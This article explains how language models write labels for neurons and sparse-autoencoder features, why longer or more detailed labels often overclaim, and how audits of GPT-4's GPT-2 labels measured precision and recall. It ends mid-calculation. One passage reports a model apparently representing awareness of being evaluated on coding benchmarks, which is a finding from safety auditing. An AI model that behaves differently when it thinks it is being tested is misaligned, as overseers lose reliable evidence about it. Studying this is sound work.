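# When richer explanations are worse: verbosity and overclaiming in machine-written interpretability labels

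## What are machine-written interpretability labels?

A machine-written interpretability label is a description in ordinary language, written by one language model, of what some internal part of another represents. Labels range from two or three words to several paragraphs. Researchers have produced them in bulk since 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to write one for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Papers also call them explanations, descriptions or interpretations.

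### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called its activation. A neuron is a component inside a layer that outputs a single number, which is high on some text and at or near zero on the rest. If a neuron's number is high at "Wednesday" and "Friday" and low elsewhere, a natural guess is that the neuron represents days of the week.

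Most neurons are messier than that and are active in several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore often work with features instead, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation x it computes

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f is a number that is never negative. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises large values of f, with the result that nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. Each f, together with its direction, is one feature. A feature has a single number per token, just as a neuron does, and the word "unit" covers both.

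There are many units to label. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI labelled has 307,200 neurons, and someone who spent five minutes on each would need 25,600 hours, or about thirteen working years. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Roughly 65% of those never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about twelve million to describe. Most SAEs are smaller. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, put the typical size at 16,384 to 262,144 features and note that researchers who inspect features by hand usually get through about a hundred.

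### The labelling pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the standard procedure step by step. They run ten million tokens of text through the model and record where each unit is active. From the record they pick activating examples, which are snippets of text on which the unit fires. They give 40 of these, each 32 tokens long and with the active tokens marked, to a language model called the explainer, and ask it for the common pattern. Its answer is the label. Then a scorer, which is also a language model, receives the label and a different set of snippets and has to pick out the ones that activate the unit. The better its picks, the higher the label's grade. On this test a label assigned at random gets a median of 0.51, about what guessing would give, and the pipeline's own labels get 0.74. (OpenAI's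 original scorer had the harder job of predicting how strongly the neuron would fire at each token.)

The paper illustrates the procedure with a real feature. The displayed snippets include "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "and a return of responsibility". The explainer's label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns, reversals and shifts of position, state or context. Using this label, the scorer has to distinguish a snippet about needing to go back from one about frozen pizzas, which is easy. It would probably do as well with the label "going back". The displayed snippets don't suggest that the feature is active on movement in general, and the "return" in "a return of responsibility" is a noun, not a preposition or verb.

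Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200, while grading those labels with the test just described costs nearly $6,000.

### Short labels and long ones

GPT-4 labeled one GPT-2 neuron "days of the week". Anyone can check this label by typing a sentence with a weekday in it and seeing whether the neuron activates. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and found that the neuron was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries.

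Labels of about this length are common. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features annotated by human experts and found a mean of 2.98 words per annotation. Explainers tend to write somewhat more, partly because of their instructions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the explainer is asked to write one or two sentences that are "specific and concise". Paulo and colleagues ask theirs for a concise description that also "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns".

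Natural language autoencoders produce far longer descriptions. Each is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that turns the text back into an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied one to Claude Opus 4.6 as it worked on a rhyming couplet. The prompt supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The autoencoder produced five paragraphs, a little over 200 words, from the single activation at the line break after that line. The paragraphs describe a playful verse, probably for children, about an animal that takes a carrot, and propose several endings involving the word "rabbit".

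The description's main point was right, since Opus 4.6 ended the couplet with "rabbit". But the description also mentions a header reading "Foolish poetry!", a request for help with some rhymes, and the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", none of which were in the prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives the white jacket as an example of an invented detail. "Days of the week" makes one claim, which is partly wrong, while the five paragraphs make a dozen or more, and a reader without the prompt could not tell which of these were accurate.

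### What the explainer has to go on

For an ordinary label, the explainer gets a few dozen snippets at most, and usually much or all of that evidence comes from the snippets on which the unit is most active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, it gets ten, drawn from the hundred with the strongest activity. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it gets up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range of activity. Paulo and colleagues provide 40, more than in either of those papers, but these amount to 1,280 tokens out of ten million, or about one in 7,800.

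The choice of snippets can change the label completely. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that the explainer labelled from two different sets of examples. Given only the strongest examples, it wrote about the concept of a buffer, something that shields one thing from another, in contexts including physical barriers, chemical reactions and data processing. Given examples from the whole range of activity, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", as in the television series. The second label scored 0.93 on the test described above. The first scored 0.74, so despite its detail it had missed a good part of what the feature was active on. But a wider sample is not always better. For a feature that concerned food and leftovers, the label from the mixed examples was a vague remark about prepositions and possession and scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest examples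 was about food and scored 0.89.

Weak activity is a problem even for very short labels. Templeton and colleagues named the best-known SAE feature after the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but it is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming features after their strongest examples "gives a false sense of security", because most of the time when this feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour, so it matters most that the name fits those. Both points seem right, since the name describes the feature's strong activity well but the rest poorly.

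The snippets also show only the text on which the unit was active, not how that activity changes the model's output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and the snippets don't show which. Some units are hard to explain from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

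Finding these things out takes experiments. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on a misspelt variable name in a snippet of Python. It also fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector, but it did fire on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos. They labelled it "errors in code", and cautioned that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error. To test whether the feature affected the model's output, they forced it to a high value while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. These tests support both what the label includes and what it leaves out. An explainer that receives 40 snippets and writes one sentence has run none of them, but it can produce a label that looks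 the same.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers had terms for this problem before anyone used GPT-4 to label neurons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which draws on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can be either without being the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. It argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

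Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by rating it. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful it is rather than whether it is faithful.

They had explanations of a model's decisions in mind, whereas a label describes a unit. Their distinction also applies to labels, where faithfulness means agreement between the label and what the network does. This agreement has two parts, because a label may be right about when a unit is active and wrong about its role. Huang and colleagues therefore test labels in two ways. They check whether the neuron is active on all the text that fits the label and on no other text, and they separately change the neuron's value to see whether the model's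 output changes as expected from the label. A label can pass the first test and fail the second, because a network may encode information in a place where it doesn't use it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat every feature description as a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected activating examples. Support is moderate if the label also predicts the feature's activity on unseen text, and stronger if it survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By that standard, every label starts with weak support, whatever its length, because the explainer saw only selected examples.

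### Who uses labels

The most common use of these labels is search. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets researchers search for features by label and shows each label next to examples that activate the feature. A bad label does little harm there because readers can check it against the examples.

Researchers also use labels to choose features for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation to change what the model writes. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The label's accuracy matters more in steering, because researchers are using a name derived from input text to predict the feature's effect on output.

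Labels matter most in audits before a model's release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this lead by finding training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers, which would account for the behavior.

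Other findings are harder to confirm. Anthropic also reports that the descriptions indicated the model was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such results indirectly. For instance, they made test scenarios more realistic, and the figure fell. But they have no record of the model's beliefs to compare with the descriptions, whereas they could check the white jacket against the prompt. An auditor reading a detailed description of what a model was representing needs to know how much of that detail the evidence supports.

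## What does a label claim, and when does detail claim too much?

The label "days of the week" is a noun phrase, so it can't be true or false until a reviewer turns it into a statement about the neuron. Huang and colleagues read every label as the hypothesis that the unit is active on all and only the inputs that fit the label. "All" means that every mention of a day of the week should activate the neuron, so its failure to activate on "Thursday" counts against the label. "Only" means that nothing else should activate it, but this neuron was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Almost no label meets this standard without exceptions, but a reviewer can count the exceptions.

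Counting requires deciding what fits the label. Huang and colleagues treat a label's meaning as a set of strings. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set includes "2001" and "the year before 2002". The set is infinite, so they test only a sample. A test might use the numerals 2000 to 2003, plus "pizza" and "$5.75" as inputs that should leave the neuron inactive. Even this label needs interpreting, since some readers would exclude 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues, who remark that explanations "often need their own explanations", include both years.

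Vaguer labels require more interpretation from the reader. Neuronpedia lists two labels for one GPT-2 feature, written by different explainers: "verbs related to stopping or preventing actions" and "expressions related to cessation or interruption". The labels differ on "ceasefire", which expresses cessation but isn't a verb, so at most one of them can be right about every input, even though they look like paraphrases.

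The reviewer also has to decide how much activity counts. Huang and colleagues count any value above zero, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak response to other San Francisco landmarks would count as an error in its name. A higher threshold would exclude that response.

### Precision, recall and F1

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, treats a label as a classifier, meaning a rule that sorts texts into those that activate the unit and those that don't. Two fractions describe how well the rule works:

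precision = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) ÷ (inputs that fit the label)

recall = (inputs that fit the label and activate the unit) ÷ (inputs that activate the unit)

Precision measures the "all" half of the hypothesis, so it is 1 if every input that fits the label activates the unit, and it falls when the label is too broad. Recall measures the "only" half, so it is 1 if the unit activates only on inputs that fit the label, and it falls when the label is too narrow.

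Either number is easy to maximise alone. The label "any text" has perfect recall for every unit, and a label that quotes one activating example word for word has perfect precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a unit is active on one input in a thousand. The label "any text" then has a precision of 0.001 and a recall of 1. The ordinary average would be about 0.5, while F1 is about 0.002.

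Some papers use "precision" and "recall" the other way round. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) treats the neuron as the predictor and the concept as what it predicts, so a neuron that is active on nearly everything that fits its label has high recall in that paper and high precision here.

A popular way of checking labels is to show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask them to rate how well a description matches those inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this method, used in several earlier studies, in effect measures only recall. The raters never see inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive, so they can't tell when a label is too broad.

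### The "don't stop" neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a paper on labelling GPT-2's neurons, credits Leo Gao, one of the team, with discovering the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad. The neuron is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covered every "stop" got a high score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) attributes this score to the scoring method, which depends disproportionately on recall. The label's recall is excellent because the word "stop" is there wherever the neuron is active. The label also wrongly predicts activity at every "bus stop", but that error barely lowers its score.

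In this case the short label overclaims, meaning it says more than the evidence supports. "Stop" is a single word, but it predicts activity on far more text than "stop after 'don't' or 'can't'" does, and most of those extra predictions are wrong. Word count is therefore a poor measure of how much a label claims. EleutherAI uses a similar case, a feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", to show the opposite mistake. The added detail in "stop, only after 'don't'" makes the label too narrow, so it is always right when it predicts activity but misses every "won't stop".

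Other researchers have found short labels that fail in the same way. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature had the existing label "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined a feature whose label covered all English contractions ending in "n't", but the feature was active on "can't" and inactive on "won't" and "don't". Labels leave out real restrictions often enough that Kim and colleagues list two categories of this failure. "Missed Syntax" means that the label omits a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix, and "Missed Context" that it omits a shared topic, domain or tone.

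Brief labels also fail to tell units apart. In the 722 expert annotations that McCann reanalysed, "plural nouns" is the whole annotation for 101 features. In separate notes, the annotator describes some of these features as active in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", qualifiers that the label omits. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 have a note with a hedge such as "mostly" or "except".

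Sometimes the data don't show the restriction to the explainer. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, imagine a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably write "Tom", and the label will still get a perfect score. To see how often their own labels were too broad, they had language models turn a subset of them into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels had an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, and it suits labels about particular words better than labels about topics, so the proportion may not carry over to other features.

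### What the extra words do

If length doesn't show how much a label claims, a reviewer has to look at what each added phrase does. It may be padding, which leaves the claim unchanged. It may widen the label by adding an alternative, or narrow it by adding a qualifier. Or it may make a new kind of claim, about a cause, a purpose or a belief.

Han and colleagues tested the label "English negative contractions using 'n't,' often in auxiliary or modal verb constructions". The second half is padding, because English attaches "n't" only to auxiliary and modal verbs, as in "isn't" and "can't". Even if other verbs could take "n't", the word "often" means the label would still cover them. A phrase is padding if deleting it doesn't change which inputs fit the label, so checking for it requires no data from the network. Padding doesn't make a label false, but it can make the label seem more informative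 than it is. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to grade labels and instructs it to be conservative about vague words such as "things", "terms" and "context words".

Labels usually list alternatives with "or". For example, Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "instances of the word 'stop' or its variations", which also covers "stopped" and "stopping". Adding an alternative only adds inputs that fit the label, so it can raise recall but never lower it. It lowers precision if the unit is active less often on the new inputs than on the old ones. A test should check each alternative separately, using inputs that fit only that one. Otherwise a frequent word that activates the unit can hide a rarer one that doesn't.

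Explainers also write "and" where "or" would be more accurate. GPT-4 labelled one GPT-2 neuron "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", and readers wouldn't take that to require both at once. Comma-separated lists work the same way. Under the *SAEVerbalizer* instructions, a list is acceptable only when its items describe a single property, and an unrelated list or "grab bag" gets the lowest mark. A long enough list could cover all the activating examples without identifying anything they have in common.

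Qualifiers, by contrast, narrow a label. Adding "after a negation" to "stop" removes inputs from the set that fits, so recall can't rise. The qualifier is worth including if precision rises enough to make up for any lost recall. To test it, a reviewer needs inputs that fit the rest of the label but lack the qualifier, such as "stop" in "the bus stop". The unit will be inactive on these if the qualifier is right. If it is just as active on them, the qualifier is unwarranted specificity, meaning detail that the evidence doesn't support. Qualifiers and alternatives often occur together. In another GPT-4 label, "proper names, specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists", the word "specifically" narrows "proper names" and the list after it widens the result again.

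Gao and colleagues use Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that adds qualifiers using this kind of test. It takes a text that activates a unit and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. Then it replaces the remaining tokens with a blank filler to see which ones matter. For "please don't stop", it would presumably discard "please" and keep "don't". The resulting pattern contains only words that the activation depended on, at least in that example. However, the method can describe only short sequences of tokens, and its patterns can be too narrow. For one feature, they had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were almost never wrong but missed nearly half of the activity.

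*SAEVerbalizer* and similar schemes grade a label against its activating examples, which can't always show whether a qualifier is needed. Dugan and colleagues trained one of their detectors on academic peer reviews. One of its features responds to the word "see" when it points the reader to another passage. The feature's label, which ends with the words "in academic reviews", scored 0.867. Every text in that dataset is an academic review, so the final phrase could not have been wrong there. We don't know whether the feature would also activate on "see page 40" in a cookbook.

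A few qualifiers can't be conditions for a feature's activation because they describe text that comes later. Neuronpedia labels one GPT-2 feature "the word 'don't' followed by a verb suggesting a prohibition or warning". GPT-2 computes each activation from the current token and the ones before it, so if the feature is active at "don't", the verb that follows can't have influenced it. The label could still be accurate if the feature is active at the verb, or if the earlier text already makes a warning likely, but the activating examples alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases from coincidence.

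Qualifiers can still improve a label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which describes neurons with logical formulas instead of sentences, explained their behaviour better when it allowed longer formulas.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a reviewer tests several labels for a unit like the "don't stop" neuron on four groups of 100 inputs. The unit is active on 90 of the inputs where "stop" follows a negation and on 5 of those where "stop" appears without one. It is inactive on all the inputs where "quit" or "end" follows a negation, and on all the unrelated text.

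| Label | Inputs that fit | Active among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | 200 | 95 | 0.475 | 1.000 | 0.644 |
| "Stop after a negation" | 100 | 90 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| "Stop after a negation, in motivational text" | 40 | 36 | 0.900 | 0.379 | 0.533 |
| "Stop, quit or end after a negation" | 200 | 90 | 0.450 | 0.947 | 0.610 |
| "Stop after a negation, used to encourage perseverance" | 100 | 90 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.923 |

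Adding "after a negation" to the label "stop" nearly doubles its precision, and the only active inputs it excludes are the five without a negation. The unit is active on 90% of the inputs where "stop" follows a negation and on 5% of those where it doesn't.

Adding "in motivational text" makes the label worse, though it looks like the same sort of improvement. The unit is active on 36 of the 40 motivational inputs and 54 of the other 60 negated "stop" inputs. That is 90% in both cases, so whether the text is motivational makes no difference to how often the unit is active. With the qualifier, the label fails to predict more than half of the unit's activity. Precision stays at 0.90, so a reviewer who only checked whether texts that fit the label activate the unit would find nothing wrong. An explainer could easily make this mistake if most of its snippets came from motivational writing.

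The label with "quit or end" has the opposite fault. Its precision is 0.45 because 90 of the 100 inputs for "stop" are active, but none of the 100 for the alternatives are. Testing "quit" and "end" separately would show that they don't belong in the label. F1 alone would not reveal this, since the label's score of 0.610 is close to the 0.644 for plain "stop", which lacks a qualifier and has no alternatives to remove.

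All these numbers depend on which inputs the reviewer chose. If the reviewer had left out the inputs where "stop" appears without a negation, the labels "stop" and "stop after a negation" would fit the same 100 inputs, and both would get an F1 of 0.947. Those inputs are hard negatives, meaning they nearly fit the better label, or fit part of it, but mostly leave the unit inactive. Without them, the reviewer can't tell which label overclaims. Dugan and colleagues suggest better sampling of hard negatives to fix their own overly broad labels.

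### Claims about causes, purposes and beliefs

Adding "used to encourage perseverance" to the label leaves every number in the table unchanged because it doesn't alter which inputs fit. In that respect it resembles padding, but it may be false. The unit might instead help the model complete song lyrics, or have no effect on its output. Testing when the unit is active can't distinguish between these possibilities, however many inputs are used.

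Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what goes together with what, what happens when someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusals, researchers may say that they can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that this intervention works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack. A claim about which change would have made the model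 refuse a specific prompt that it answered belongs to the third level.

Joshi and colleagues place the usual evidence for machine-written labels at the lowest level of this scheme. That evidence is that the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, which doesn't confirm any causal role. Readers nonetheless take the label to mean that the feature corresponds to the concept it names. A label that names a purpose goes further beyond the evidence. To support it, researchers would have to change the unit's value and observe the output, and even a clear effect on encouraging sentences would not prove that the unit's purpose is encouragement. Claims about a model's beliefs, such as the description of Claude Opus 4.6 as representing its user as a native Russian speaker, are even harder to support. A list of inputs that fit that description would not have confirmed it.

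Claims about a unit's effect can also be the most accurate ones available. EleutherAI describes a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that is active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer could find no pattern in them. The tokens the feature makes more likely were much more informative: "her", "she", "herself" and other forms of the same pronoun. EleutherAI gives the true explanation as "this feature promotes gendered pronouns". A scorer that checks for gendered pronouns in the activating text would mark this label as a failure. So a test based on activity can't show whether a claim about a unit's effect is true.

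### The conjunction rule

A claim about purpose adds a second statement to the label, and the label as a whole is right only if both statements are true. Probability theory limits what such additions can do. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

because every situation in which both hold is also one in which A holds. Suppose that a reviewer is 80% confident that the unit is active on "stop" after a negation and, if so, 50% confident that it serves to encourage perseverance. The reviewer should then be 40% confident in the two together. The fuller label can't be more probable than the shorter one, though people often judge that it is.

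This rule doesn't apply to qualifiers, because a qualifier changes the hypothesis rather than adding a second statement to it. On the all-and-only reading, "stop" and "stop after a negation" can't both be true, since a unit that is active only on the negated cases isn't active on every "stop". The qualifier makes the "only" claim riskier, because the label now covers fewer of the inputs that might activate the unit, and it makes the "all" claim safer for the same reason. Which effect matters more depends on the counts, and in the worked example the narrower label was much better.

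The rule matters most for descriptions several paragraphs long, in which each statement adds a claim instead of narrowing the others. If such a description contains twelve details, each independently 90% likely to be true, the chance that all twelve are true is about 28%, though about eleven should be true on average. A single verdict on the whole description wouldn't show how many details are right, so a reviewer has to check each detail separately.

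## How well did GPT-4's best-scoring neuron labels hold up?

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues published labels for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the labels and helped score them, and more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. According to OpenAI, a score that high means the label accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activity. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring labels on new sentences. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the inputs that fit their labels.

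GPT-2 came out in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, so these figures don't show how good a current model's labels are. The case still matters because much later work on scoring labels builds on this method, and because it would have missed many of the same errors whichever model had written the labels.

### Simulation scoring

The researchers ran random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of excerpts at 60,000. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activations written next to the tokens, and wrote a short phrase describing what the excerpts had in common. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), the researchers first set negative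 activations to zero, rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 10, and rounded them to whole numbers.

Next, GPT-4 acted as the scorer, which the original paper calls the simulator. It received the label and a passage without the activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. With the label "days of the week", it should predict a high number at "Wednesday" and zeros almost everywhere else. A language model gives a probability to each possible answer, so the researchers could use the average of the answers, weighted by probability. If it gave a 10% chance to 0, a 70% chance to 1 and a 20% chance to 2, the prediction was 1.1.

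Finally, the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations over all the tokens in the scoring passages. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

score = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) ÷ √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here pᵢ is the predicted activation at token i, aᵢ is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. A scorer can get a perfect score without matching the real values, for example by predicting 5 wherever the rescaled activation is 10 and 0 wherever it is 0.

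Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same method on SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and their results give a sense of the scale. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33, and "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55.

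The score also depends on which passages the scorer reads. Most neurons are active on few tokens, and ten random passages contain only 640 tokens. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a random sample this small probably won't include any strong activity unless the feature is very common, so there is little activity to predict. The usual solution is top-and-random sampling, which uses five passages from those with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Scores from random passages alone are much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues consider random passages the better test if there are enough of them.

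Even with this help, most labels did badly, so a score of 0.8 was exceptional. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4, in case the lists of numbers were making its labels worse. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12 with every format, including the original.

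Bills and colleagues also had a more direct but more expensive test, called ablation scoring. While GPT-2 XL reads a text, they replace the neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They compare this with the change that results from holding the neuron at its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) ÷ (change with the average activation)

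A prediction scores 1 if it leaves the output unchanged and 0 if it does no better than the average. Atkinson and Feucht report that the correlation score was a reasonable substitute for this one, and that people preferred higher-scoring labels. OpenAI's researchers therefore had some grounds for trusting the correlation score, which is easier to compute.

### The audit of 300 labels

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 labels with a score of at least 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and drew 300 of them at random. They took a label to mean that the neuron activates on all and only the text the label describes. They built one set of test sentences to check whether the neuron fails to activate on text that fits the label, and another to check whether it activates on text that doesn't.

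To find inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 matching words or phrases, and then for a sentence containing each one. For the label "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", GPT-3.5's list included "grateful", "cherish", "crucial" and "neglect", and one of its sentences was about being grateful for support. If the neuron was inactive at "grateful", this counted against the label's precision.

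To find activity that the label didn't cover, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 which of them fit the label. In an example for the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked "green" and "silver" but not "phoenix", "grandchildren" or "north". The words it left out counted against the label's recall.

Since GPT-3.5 could have made mistakes in either task, the researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most of the errors involved labels about spelling, so they used a program to check those. They also removed sentences where it was unclear whether the word fit the label.

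The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. On average, more than a third of the inputs that fit a label did not activate its neuron, and the label missed half of the inputs that activated the neuron. The labels still contained real information, since F1 was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired labels with neurons at random. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

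The low recall may come partly from counting any activation above zero, since OpenAI's score mostly reflects strong activity. If a neuron is strongly active on colours and weakly active on many other things, the label "color-related words" can score well and still have poor recall. A higher threshold could lower the precision of 0.64 but not raise it, because the neuron would count as inactive on more of the inputs that fit the label.

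Among the 300, the correlation between the original score and F1 was also only −0.1, so researchers couldn't use the score to pick out the most accurate of these top labels. All of them had scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations within such a narrow range are often weak, so a label with a score of 0.9 may still be better than one with a score of 0.2.

Huang and colleagues also considered whether a concept might be spread over several neurons. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the one they were testing, and F1 rose to 0.73. A classifier trained on 16 random neurons got 0.69, so most of the improvement came from having more neurons, whatever their labels.

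### Labels with a "specifically" clause

Several of the failed labels that Huang and colleagues present start with a general category and then add detail. In each row below, the neuron was active on one input that fit the label, inactive on another that also fit, and active in a sentence unrelated to the label.

| Label | Fits, active | Fits, inactive | Doesn't fit, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| "years, specifically four-digit years" | 1959, when Castro took power | 2003 | Revamping a website |
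| "proper names, specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists" | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | A software engineer at work |
| "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots" | Raspberry Pi | Ubuntu | Getting a restraining order |

The inputs in the third column all fit both the general and the detailed parts of the label. The number 2003 has four digits, Hawking was a scientist, and Ubuntu is a version of Linux. So even a reader who took "specifically" as narrowly as possible would have made the wrong prediction. GPT-4 may have mentioned Linux and robots because both appeared in the five excerpts it was given. One miss per label is enough to show that added detail doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not to show how often the detail is wrong.

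Such labels are also hard to test because it isn't clear what they predict. Another of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron is active on question marks, one reader will call the label right because question marks end sentences, and another will call it wrong because they aren't periods. The phrase "related to", which occurs in more than 30% of the labels, is similarly ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. People defending such a label can nearly always find a reading that fits the results, even though the label looks precise.

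In other cases, a detail makes the label too narrow. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as whether the pandemic had a "negligible" or "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activity was similar in both sets of sentences, so the evidence doesn't support limiting the label to small changes. Of 100 labels that Huang and colleagues inspected for missed activity, at least six had the same problem with opposites. For example, one label was about the word "below", but its neuron was also active on "above".

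The neuron labeled "days of the week" was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and the days it missed did not follow "on". The preposition evidently matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the neuron was active on "every Wednesday evening". For most labels, though, the missed activity was on inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of their own. This would be expected if single neurons represent several unrelated things.

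### Why the scores were so high

Huang and colleagues explain how a label can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but whose label covers both 2000 and 2001. If half of the test sentences contain "2000" and the other half "2001", the label's precision is 0.5. In simulation scoring, the five top-activating passages all contain "2000", and the scorer gets these right. The label's error can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages.

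Let n be the share of passages that contain "2001". The chance that one random passage doesn't contain it is 1 − n, and the chance that none of the five do is (1 − n)⁵. The chance that at least one does is therefore

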